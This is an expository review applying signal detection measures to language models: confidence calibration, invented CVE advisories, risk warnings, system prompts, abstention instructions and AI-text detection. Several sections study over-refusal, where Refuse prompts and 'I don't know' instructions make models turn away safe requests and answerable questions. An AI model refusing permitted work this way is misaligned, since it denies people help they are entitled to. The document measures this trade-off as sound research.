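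The size of the effect is uncertain. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), reanalysed the answers with better marking and a different measure of how well log-probabilities track correctness. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, that measure rose clearly only for Llama-3-8B-Base. It was nearly flat for the other two models and for a fourth, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. But accuracy still fell in all four, so the answers must have changed.

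The advisories in the CVE study also came from the model, so a different prompt or temperature could have lowered the share of "Reliable" verdicts without making the rater any stricter. Collecting verdicts on the CVE-ID itself avoids this problem, because the ID is the same at every temperature.

### Unequal variances

The usual formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. The unequal-variance model drops that assumption. It gives the noise curve a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal curve a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the criterion at k:

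FA = Φ(−k)

H = Φ((μ − k)/σ)

Applying z to both lines and eliminating k gives a straight line with a slope of 1/σ:

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(FA)

A slope below 1 therefore means that the evidence varies more for signal items than for noise items. Subtracting z(FA) from both sides shows what happens to the simple d′:

z(H) − z(FA) = μ/σ + (1/σ − 1) × z(FA)

Unless σ is 1, the false-alarm rate remains on the right-hand side of the equation, so d′ changes with the criterion. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) illustrates this with an observer whose μ is 0.5 and σ is 1.5.

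| Criterion k | H | FA | Simple d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 16% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 63% | 50% | 0.33 |
| −1 | 84% | 84% | 0 |

The observer has the same evidence in every row, and would choose correctly in about 61% of forced-choice pairs. Yet with a lenient criterion the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, and d′ suggests no sensitivity at all. A better measure, d_a, divides the distance between the means by an average of the two widths:

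d_a = μ/√((1 + σ²)/2)

For this observer d_a is 0.39 at every criterion.

Larger samples do not fix the problem with the simple d′. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had equal sensitivity but different criteria. They confirmed earlier simulations in which d′ often showed a false difference in sensitivity. In those earlier simulations, more data made the false result more likely, until every experiment produced it, so replication would not expose the error. Levi and colleagues recommend d_a calculated from several points on the ROC curve. They found that even AUC can mislead if the analyst joins a few points with straight lines, because the lines cut off part of the area, and the amount lost depends on the observer's bias.

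In his first study, Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. He suggests that models have learned some correct answers thoroughly and others barely, which spreads out their log-probabilities, while errors cluster in between. Human recognition memory shows a similar pattern. In the follow-up, however, the slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, and Llama-3-8B-Base rose from 0.78 in the first study to 1.18. Better marking can't explain that change, because an earlier version of the follow-up got the same figure with the old marks. The reason may be that the two studies grouped the log-probabilities differently. The slope does differ between models, but these results don't establish that it is always below 1.

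### Fluent errors

Cacioli also calculated the probability that each model assigned to answers it had not written. He first compared correct answers from the datasets with the models' own errors. Sensitivity (d_a) was about zero, and in most conditions the correct answers were slightly less probable than the errors. When he compared the same correct answers with randomly chosen wrong ones, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. Choosing the more probable of two answers, one correct and one wrong, would be right about half the time in the first comparison and 89% to 99% of the time in the second.

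Both results can be true of one model. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 50% and "Canberra" 30%, and divides the other 20% among thousands of answers. "Canberra" is far more probable than a random wrong answer, but less probable than "Sydney", the model's most likely error.

Cacioli concludes that the models have a signal of truth, hidden by the fluency of their own errors. The evidence fits this, but neither comparison isolates the signal. The first is too hard because a model's errors had to be probable enough for the model to write them, so they are not a random sample of falsehoods. The errors are also in the model's own words, while a dataset's answer may use a phrase that the model would rarely produce.

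The second comparison is too easy because many random wrong answers don't fit the question, such as a river for a "who" question. A high d_a could therefore reflect relevance as much as truth. In a separate four-choice test, the two instruction-tuned models picked the correct answer 97.5% of the time, but Cacioli acknowledges that the wrong options should have been harder. A fairer comparison would use believable wrong answers from another source, in the same style as the correct ones.

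Log-probability is still useful for comparing a model's own answers. With Llama-3-8B-Base's correct answers as the signal and its errors as the noise, the AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.86. Both groups benefit from the model's own phrasing, so that advantage cancels out. When the texts come from different sources, the advantage can completely hide which answers are correct.

If a human reader's sense of plausibility works in a similar way, it should be a poor guide to whether an advisory is true. ChatGPT's invented advisories will sound typical because it has learned what advisories usually contain. Genuine ones are often terse or have missing fields and odd dates, so they might look less convincing. Abdullah and colleagues never had their rater judge the genuine advisories, so their study can't show whether this happened. A person's impression also differs from a log-probability, since a security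 expert may notice an impossible version number in an otherwise fluent text.

Average log-probability is less likely to reveal a wrong guess in a long advisory. If each token in a 60-token text has a probability of 0.9, the average corresponds to 0.90 per token. Replacing one token with a guessed product name that has a probability of 0.01 lowers this only to 0.83, although the whole advisory may now be about the wrong software. The same guess would be obvious in a one-word answer, where there are no other words to raise the average.

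*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found confident errors in cases where Llama and Gemma models had the right knowledge. Many of these wrong answers had a high probability and varied little in meaning when the model answered repeatedly, while many correct answers had lower certainty. No single certainty threshold separated wrong answers from correct ones well.

Stated confidence is still unreliable in newer models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were usually less confident when wrong, but often still highly confident, and their ratings did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which confidence ratings for claims in biographies separated true from false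 with an AUC of 0.88. However, only five of the claims were false, and one of those had a confidence rating of at least 0.90.

### What instruction tuning changed

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is Llama-3-8B-Base after further training to follow instructions. At a temperature of 1 on TriviaQA, the two models' sensitivity differed by only 0.055, but their criteria differed by 0.48, and the Instruct model was more lenient. The extra training seems to have raised the probabilities the model gives its answers in general, without making those probabilities much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli infers that a model that has become too lenient in this way needs a new threshold, not more knowledge. He also tried instructions in the prompt, but asking for caution shifted the criterion c by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by between 0.11 and 0.25.

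This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, so it can't establish what instruction tuning usually does. With better marking, the gap in sensitivity is still small, at about 0.12. The slopes are 0.91 for the instruction-tuned model and 1.18 for the base model, so the training may have changed the shape of the evidence as well as its general level.

### The marking program's own errors

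Cacioli's conclusions also depend on a program that marked answers by comparing them with a list of accepted ones. In the first study, the program missed 30.1% of correct answers. He considered this fairly harmless, reasoning that it would lower sensitivity equally in all conditions. For the follow-up, he checked the program against 1,200 human judgements and found that it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. It tended to fail when a model put the right answer inside a longer sentence, and some models are wordier than others.

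The program's hit rate, the share of correct answers it marked as correct, depended on writing style. Correcting the program raised Mistral's measured accuracy on TriviaQA from 42.7% to 56.0% and lowered its AUC from 0.86 to 0.79. The old marks had therefore made Mistral's log-probabilities look more informative than they were, whereas Cacioli had assumed the error was harmless. Even after the correction, 18.4% of the answers the program rejects are right.

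Marking errors are especially damaging in research on confidence, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. Using two human markers does not guarantee accurate marks either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), human markers labelled many requests for clarification as wrong answers instead of abstentions. Two markers both saw 19 of these replies and agreed on the wrong label every time.

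### Confidence in one's own answers

Psychologists distinguish between telling signal from noise and telling one's own correct answers from errors. For the second task, a hit is high confidence in a correct answer and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. The AUC for these hits and false alarms depends partly on how easy the original task was. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that someone who can only guess gets answers right by luck, so no confidence rating could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

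Their preferred measure, meta-d′, takes this into account. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the actual confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the d′ for the original task measures efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the available evidence, and a ratio of 0.7 means 30% of it is lost.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". After each decision they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected most but not all of the evidence. AUC could give the opposite ranking. Because the first task was easier, DeepSeek had a higher AUC on it than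 Mistral had on the second, even though DeepSeek's ratio was lower.

An early version of Cacioli's follow-up also reported these ratios, but the current version withdraws them. Meta-d′ requires a decision between two alternatives, which an open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't provide. Cacioli used correctness in place of the two alternatives, so d′ and meta-d′ came from the same table of correctness and confidence. That forces the ratio towards 1, and any departure from 1 reflects unequal variances rather than efficiency.

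In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions with its internal numbers stored at two levels of precision. The ratio for arts questions went from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, but the ranking of subjects by AUC did not change. Cacioli attributed the reversal to shifts in d′, but it may need little explanation if the ratio never measured efficiency on open questions.

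The question of whether a CVE-ID is real has two possible answers, so meta-d′ could be used. But the ratio meta-d′/d′ would be unstable if d′ were close to zero, as it might well be for obscure vulnerabilities.

For open questions, Cacioli now measures how much of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness disappears once its log-probability is known. At 0%, the log-probability is uninformative, and at 100%, one could always tell from it whether the answer is right. These are the results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

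| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty removed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 26% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 21% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 15% | 0.76 |

The most accurate model had the least informative log-probabilities on these questions, but on the other set, the models' rankings for accuracy and informativeness were unrelated. Informativeness matters to someone who can leave doubtful questions unanswered. If each model kept only the half of its answers with the highest log-probabilities, accuracy would rise by 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base and by 17 for Gemma. In all four models, the log-probabilities were least informative for science and technology, the subject closest to software vulnerabilities.

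## Risk warnings and system prompts

Raising the temperature changed the models' answers as well as the criterion. Experimenters can avoid this confound by asking for a verdict on each of the same items and changing only the instructions. If sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are separate in language models, a warning about one kind of mistake should change c and leave d′ roughly the same. Two experiments from 2026 mostly support this prediction.

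### Warning a model about one answer

After their experiment on confidence ratings, Servajean and Servajean tested risk warnings. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 again judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, came from speech or writing, or was missing a "the". Each model did each task with three different prompts. One didn't mention risk, one described the first of the two possible answers as high-risk, and one described the second as high-risk. Each estimate used 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for the others, with each sentence in a new conversation.

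The paper calls the two answers S1 and S2 and treats S2 as "yes". A positive c therefore means the model is biased toward answering S1, and a negative c means it is biased toward answering S2.

| Task | Model | c, warned about S1 | c, no warning | c, warned about S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| | Mistral | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
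| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| | DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| | Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| | Mistral | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 after one warning and above +0.6 after the other. The other two models' criteria usually moved in the right direction but not as far. The two warnings that had no clear effect were the one about S1 for DeepSeek in the task of detecting a missing "the", and the one about S2 for Mistral in the task of telling speech from writing.

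The rates below show how these shifts affect GPT-5 on the first task. Its d′ there was about 3.2 in the confidence experiment, and the warnings did not clearly change it. The rates are calculated from that d′ and the three values of c, and the accuracy assumes equal numbers of S1 and S2 sentences.

| Condition | S2 sentences answered S2 | S1 sentences answered S2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned about S1 | 99% | 16% | 91% |
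| No warning | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Warned about S2 | 76% | 0.5% | 87% |

Under each warning, GPT-5 avoided the mistake described as risky in the prompt but made more of the other kind. The resulting drop in accuracy does not mean that it became worse at telling real CVE-IDs from fake ones.

The prompts didn't specify the loss from each kind of error, so we can't tell whether any model shifted its criterion by the right amount. By the formula for the optimal criterion, GPT-5's c of 0.93 would suit someone who loses about 20 times as much from a wrong S2 response as from a wrong S1 response. DeepSeek had almost the same d′ on this task but a c of only 0.31, which would suit a ratio of about 3. Both are defensible readings of "high risk", but a developer who switched between them without changing the prompt would get a very different balance of errors.

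### When the warning changes sensitivity too

Servajean and Servajean compared d′ between conditions 27 times. They found no significant difference in 19 comparisons, a significant difference that was possibly too small to matter in four, and a clear difference in the other four. In the task of telling speech from writing, DeepSeek's d′ differed by 13% between the two warnings, and GPT-5's differed by 18% between the warning about S2 and no warning. In the search for a missing "the", GPT-5's d′ under the warning about S1 differed by 41% from its value with no warning and by 37% from its value under the warning about S2.

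With 10,000 sentences per condition, a difference of about 40% is too large to dismiss as noise. Part of the difference might come from the usual formula, because d′ changes with the criterion when the two bell curves have different widths. Unequal widths probably don't explain all of it, since d′ should then have changed steadily as c went from −1.43 to −0.03 to 0.77, but it changed a lot over the first step and hardly at all over the second. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, and a warning might affect how carefully it checks a sentence. Whatever the cause, an experimenter can't assume that a prompt that moves the criterion doesn't change sensitivity.

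Laubrock reports a similar pattern in models judging whether texts are true. Attempts to bias the answers mainly moved the criterion, but d′ also changed enough that Laubrock compared models only on identical prompts. Laubrock also tested prompts that stated how common one kind of item was. Base models moved the criterion only 6% to 51% as far as the stated rate would justify. After further training, five of the six models moved it too far, 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as justified, and changing the wording changed the size of the shift. Prompts can therefore move the criterion in the intended direction quite reliably, but the size of the shift is hard to predict. In Cacioli's small models, asking for caution hardly moved the criterion.

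Servajean and Servajean's tasks don't depend on memory, whereas judging a CVE-ID does. The two researchers also say that their work doesn't address hallucination, where a model is highly confident but wrong. A model that is certain about an invented vulnerability may not treat a warning as relevant to its answer.

### Seventy-two system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages, and it can strongly affect how cautious a chatbot is. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how system prompts affect a model's willingness to refuse requests. They treated unsafe requests as the signal and refusal as the "yes" response, so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. A low c means the model refuses readily.

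The prompts came in eight families, each with its own priority. "Answer" prompts favoured direct help, "Refuse" prompts favoured preventing harm, "Clarify" prompts favoured asking about unclear intentions, and "Evidence" prompts discouraged guessing. The other four told the model to respect higher-ranking instructions, to treat quoted text as data, to offer safe alternatives, or to analyse harmful text without acting on it. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might read only "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one gave conditions for refusing or answering, and the third level added what to do in doubtful cases. Each level in each family had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

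Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, which contains only harmful ones, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look dangerous. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered a much smaller set.

The researchers measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, which is the variation the factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

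| Factor | Effect on c | Effect on d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |

Prompt family and clarity both affected the criterion (c) more than sensitivity (d′). Partial eta squared can make these effects look large because it leaves out variation due to other factors, and the models differed greatly. Prompt family accounts for only about 2% of the total variation in c and less than 1% in d′. Among the ten models that answered every request, d′ ranged from 1.0 to 3.0, so a developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds has far more to gain from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt.

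The average c was 0.55 under Answer prompts and 0.30 under Refuse prompts, and all 13 models had a lower c under Refuse prompts. Clearer prompts also led to more refusals, with an average c of 0.51 for vague prompts, 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback. The average d′ at these three levels was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. Among the prompt families, Answer prompts had a significantly higher d′ (2.46) than Evidence prompts (2.25) and Clarify prompts (2.28). This gap of about 0.2 in d′ affects the hit and false-alarm rates less than the 0.25 gap in c between Answer and Refuse prompts. A change of 0.25 in c moves z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25 each, while a change of 0.2 in d′ moves each by only 0.1 if c stays the same.

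### What refusals of unsafe requests alone would suggest

For a model with the average d′ of 2.37, the two values of c correspond to the following rates.

| Prompt family | Refuses unsafe requests | Refuses safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 74% | 4.1% |
| Refuse | 81% | 6.9% |

The table uses one d′ for both rows, so the model separates safe from unsafe requests equally well in each. With Refuse prompts, it refuses more of both kinds, and refusals of safe requests go up by two thirds. A benchmark made up entirely of unsafe requests would record only the rise from 74% to 81%. Its users would naturally conclude that Refuse prompts made the model better at recognising danger, as they would about clearer prompts. The benchmark would also rank Answer prompts last, although their average d′ was higher than that of the Evidence and Clarify prompts.

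The Refuse prompts may still be the right choice if helping with one dangerous request does far more harm than turning away several innocent users. To judge that, a developer needs to know both how often the model helps with dangerous requests and how often it turns away innocent users.

### How reliable the refusal results are

Gupta and Tanwisuth used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to sort more than two million responses into six kinds, including refusals, clarifying questions and safe alternatives. The model labelled each response three times, without the original request and with differently worded instructions each time. The three labels matched for 75% of responses, and a further round of automated judging settled nearly all the rest. One person then labelled 105 responses and agreed with the final label on 72 of them, or 69%.

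That figure understates how well the judge did for this purpose, because d′ and c depend only on whether a response was a refusal. On that question, the published breakdown of disagreements implies that the person and the judge agreed on between 91 and 95 of the 105 responses. The remaining errors could still matter if they are more common under some prompts than others. The person and the judge disagreed most about responses that offered a safe alternative, and one family of prompts encourages such responses. All 105 responses also came from the three proprietary models, so the check doesn't cover the ten models that supplied most of the data.

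A more serious problem is that the analysis counts every response other than a refusal as a "no". It records a miss when a model recognises a dangerous request and replies with a clarifying question or a safe alternative, just as it does when the model provides the dangerous help. Across all the items in the study, Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. The lower d′ under these prompts may therefore mean only that the models expressed suspicion through questions, which the analysis doesn't count. Gupta and Tanwisuth accept that they measured how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, not how well the models recognise harm.

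The results for the three proprietary models are based on 28 to 30 requests each. Of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered, only eight were unsafe, so one unsafe request changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest d′ in the study, at 4.08, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with the others on a larger set. The main finding holds when these three models are left out and when every model is scored on the same 28 requests.

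| Data | Family: c | Family: d′ | Clarity: c | Clarity: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all their requests | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Ten models, 850 requests | 0.360 | 0.063 | 0.260 | 0.002 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | 0.215 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

The paper's ROC curves are also theoretical rather than measured. The researchers averaged each model's d′ over the prompts and drew the curve that two normal distributions of equal width would produce. If the widths differ, some of the variation in d′ between prompt families comes from shifts in the criterion. The researchers could have estimated the slope from each model's hit and false-alarm rates for each family, but most of those points probably lie too close together to give a precise estimate.

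### Permission to say "I don't know"

Neither experiment tested telling the model to admit when it doesn't know, which is probably the first instruction someone worried about invented advisories would try. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *I-CALM* with PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and things. Whenever a model declined to answer, they made it guess, so they knew whether the answer it had held back was right.

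Here, the signal is a question that the model gets right, and a "yes" is giving an answer. The d′ and c below are calculated from the published rates for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. The last three prompts listed the points for each outcome.

| Instruction | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 99% | 95% | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 47% | 12% | 1.1 | +0.6 |
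| Right +1, wrong −1, "I don't know" +0.4 | 90% | 52% | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Right +1, wrong −100, "I don't know" +0.4 | 91% | 53% | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Right +1, wrong −1, "I don't know" +40 | 68% | 22% | 1.2 | +0.1 |

The simple instruction to admit uncertainty removed most of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. Sensitivity hardly changed, while the criterion moved by 2.7. The same instruction affected other models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still gave 84% of its right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2% of the questions.

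The announced points also moved the criterion, but not in the way that maximizing the expected score would require. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 70% sure, and with a penalty of 100 points only when it is more than 99.4% sure. GPT-5 mini behaved almost identically under both penalties. When "I don't know" was worth 40 points and a right answer only 1, it should never have answered, yet it still gave two thirds of its right answers. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose work only if models respond to the stated penalty, so developers may have to train them to do that.

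Some evidence suggests that models apply something like a threshold to internal confidence signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton found that models abstained less often when these signals were strengthened and more often when they were weakened. Prompts could work by moving the threshold, changing the signals, or both.

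An instruction to abstain causes few unnecessary refusals when the model has good evidence about which questions it can answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that such an instruction eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but also led them to decline 10% of the answerable items. The paper's 100-item stress test could not have revealed these unnecessary refusals, because abstaining was correct on every item.

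Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. They recommend comparing models at the same answer rate. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer false statements, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

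### A warning that halves the fake advisories

The same trade-off would apply to an instruction such as "say so if the ID is unknown". In an invented example, a model given 100 real and 100 fake CVE-IDs writes advisories for 80 of the fakes, but for only 40 when the instruction is added. Halving the number of advisories for fake IDs doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at telling real IDs from fake ones.

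If an advisory counts as a "yes" and the warning left d′ unchanged at 1, then H fell from 97% to 77%. Before the warning, z(H) was z(80%) + 1 = 0.84 + 1 = 1.84, and afterwards it was z(40%) + 1 = −0.25 + 1 = 0.75. The criterion rose from −1.3 to −0.2, and the model stopped writing advisories for 20 of the real vulnerabilities as well as 40 of the fake ones. With a different d′, the same drop in false alarms from 80% to 40% would come with a different loss of real advisories.

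| d′ before and after | Advisories for fake IDs | Advisories for real IDs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, then 40 | 80, then 40 |
| 1 | 80, then 40 | 97, then 77 |
| 2 | 80, then 40 | 99.8, then 96 |

The results on fake IDs are the same in every row, so anyone who tests such a warning has to report results on real IDs too. In the top row, the model declines whether or not the ID is real, while in the bottom row the warning barely reduces its answers about real IDs.

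The warning's net benefit also depends on how many of the IDs that people ask about are fake. If 50 out of every 1,000 are fake and d′ is 1, the warning would prevent 20 advisories for fake IDs and suppress about 185 for real ones.

Those 185 are a loss only if they would have been correct. When Abdullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE-IDs, none of its descriptions was mostly correct, and developers would have been better off without them. A prompt that makes a model decline most real IDs may therefore be an improvement even when d′ is zero, if the model knows as little about the real vulnerabilities as about the invented ones.

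## Recognising text written by AI

Prompts mostly move a model's criterion, but training can also change the sensitivity of its answers, even making them worse than chance. Laubrock found this when he asked six open-weight base models, and their versions post-trained as assistants, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He also inspected the models' internal states to check whether models that answered poorly lacked the information or had it but didn't use it in their answers.

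### Three sets of German texts

| Texts | Human | AI | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 61 | 239 | Psychology students; Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Newspaper segments | 38 | 65 | A local journalist; GPT-5.4, using the same facts |
| Textbook summaries | 119 | 119 | Textbook authors; ChatGPT 5.3 |

The students wrote their messages for the study and never published them, so no model could have memorized them. As far as Laubrock knows, the newspaper articles weren't available in digital form either. He cut every message to its first 25 words so that its length wouldn't reveal who wrote it.

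### Good probes and poor answers

The prompt asked each model to answer "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Laubrock took the evidence from the probabilities the model gave to these two words:

evidence = ln P("KI") − ln P("Mensch")

He averaged this over both orders of the two options, with AI texts as the signal, and calculated d′ = √2 × z(AUC), which is the usual AUC formula solved for d′. The plain answers would have been of little use, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order of the options and none with the other.

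Laubrock also trained probes to predict authorship from the internal state at the end of the prompt, and tested them on texts from sources not used in training. The table gives the median d′ for each set of texts. The medians for the answers are calculated from his published values.

| Texts | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
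| Newspaper segments | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Given one human and one AI chat message, a typical probe would pick out the AI message 83% of the time. A typical post-trained model would do so 31% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

With the same prompt, the post-trained version had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). The base models' average d′ was only about 0.09, so post-training took the average from just above chance to somewhat below it. When Laubrock included two other versions of the prompt, the average drop was similar, at 0.29, but d′ fell with all three versions in only eight of the 18 comparisons. OLMo 2 improved on the chat messages.

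### Why bias can't push sensitivity below zero

A bias towards "human" lowers the evidence for "AI" by the same amount for every text. If that amount is b, then:

P(AI text's evidence − b > human text's evidence − b) = P(AI text's evidence > human text's evidence)

The right-hand side is the AUC, so b has no effect on it. A strong bias can make a model call every text human, which reduces its accuracy to chance when half the texts are human and half are AI, but it doesn't change the order of the texts. An AUC reliably below 0.5 means that the model tends to assign more evidence for "AI" to human texts than to AI texts.

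Post-trained Qwen3 8B, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.24. Reversing its preferences would put 76% of pairs in the right order, so its answers depended on something related to authorship, but in the wrong direction. A misplaced threshold, which Villuri and colleagues found in logic problems, can't explain this, and moving the threshold can't fix it.

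A pilot test with commercial models produced both kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 14% of its own messages AI, but its confidence ratings separated human from AI messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a more lenient criterion would have helped it a lot. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, so no criterion would have helped.

The argument depends on having graded evidence, because a d′ calculated from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate can also be negative when the two bell curves differ in width. At a criterion of −2, the observer in Miyoshi and colleagues' example would have a d′ of −0.33. A small negative value can also be due to chance, as the CVE rater's −0.13 may well be.

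Laubrock's analysis of the chat messages suggests that the reversal came from the cues the models used. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But Claude and GPT-5.4 had imitated a casual group chat, and long words and adjectives were more common in the students' messages. Laubrock suspects the models relied on an outdated stereotype of AI writing, although he couldn't test this. Formality misled them about authorship, and fluency can similarly mislead judgements of truth.

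### What a model represents and what its answer uses

Laubrock separates a judgment into two steps. The model first turns the text into an internal representation, then uses some of that representation to choose an answer. Probes measure how much information the representation contains, while d′ from the answers measures how well the model uses it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B's answers on the textbook summaries had a d′ of −0.02, but no probe on those summaries scored below 2.36 in any model. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that Qwen3 could not tell the texts apart. A d′ of zero on CVE-IDs could be just as misleading, even if calculated from the model's own graded answers.

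Laubrock tested the distinction by copying internal states between two versions of Apertus. On the textbook summaries, the base version had a d′ of 0.43, which fell to −0.04 after the first stage of post-training, when the model learns to imitate example answers. He copied states halfway through the network, either at the words of the text or at the question and answer cue that followed it.

| Apertus version receiving the states | No copying | Other version's text states | Other version's question states |
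|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| After the first stage | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Copying the question states restored or destroyed the model's sensitivity, whereas copying the text states hardly changed the answers. At this depth, then, the two versions' representations of the text were interchangeable, but the versions used them differently to answer the question. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. The separation is not complete, because text states from earlier layers carried part of the change in Apertus. Laubrock could trace the authorship judgments in only these two models.

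### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock used 748 pairs of true and false statements of this kind. In all six base models, probes reached a d′ of 4.54, the highest measurable on this set.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
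| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers of the first four models. The other two models' answers didn't need fixing, and OLMo 3's got slightly worse. The Gemma base models rarely used "True" or "False", so their values before post-training are less reliable.

A plausible explanation for Apertus's negative value is that the model ignores "not". Bokaro is in India, so the negated statement about China is true, but without "not" it pairs the city with the wrong country, which would push the model towards "False". Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, the probe ranked them in reverse. After the first stage of post-training, it ranked them correctly. He didn't check,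 statement by statement, whether the models' answers agreed with the probe.

He also searched the post-training data of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Both sets contained thousands of requests to judge whether something was true, but he found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This could explain why post-training helped with the first judgment and hurt the second, so he ran an experiment to test it.

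### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 extra judgments of who had written a German news text. The labels on these judgments were correct in one condition and random in another. The table shows the resulting d′, averaged over three training runs.

| Texts judged | No extra judgments | Random labels | Correct labels |
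|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like the training examples | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

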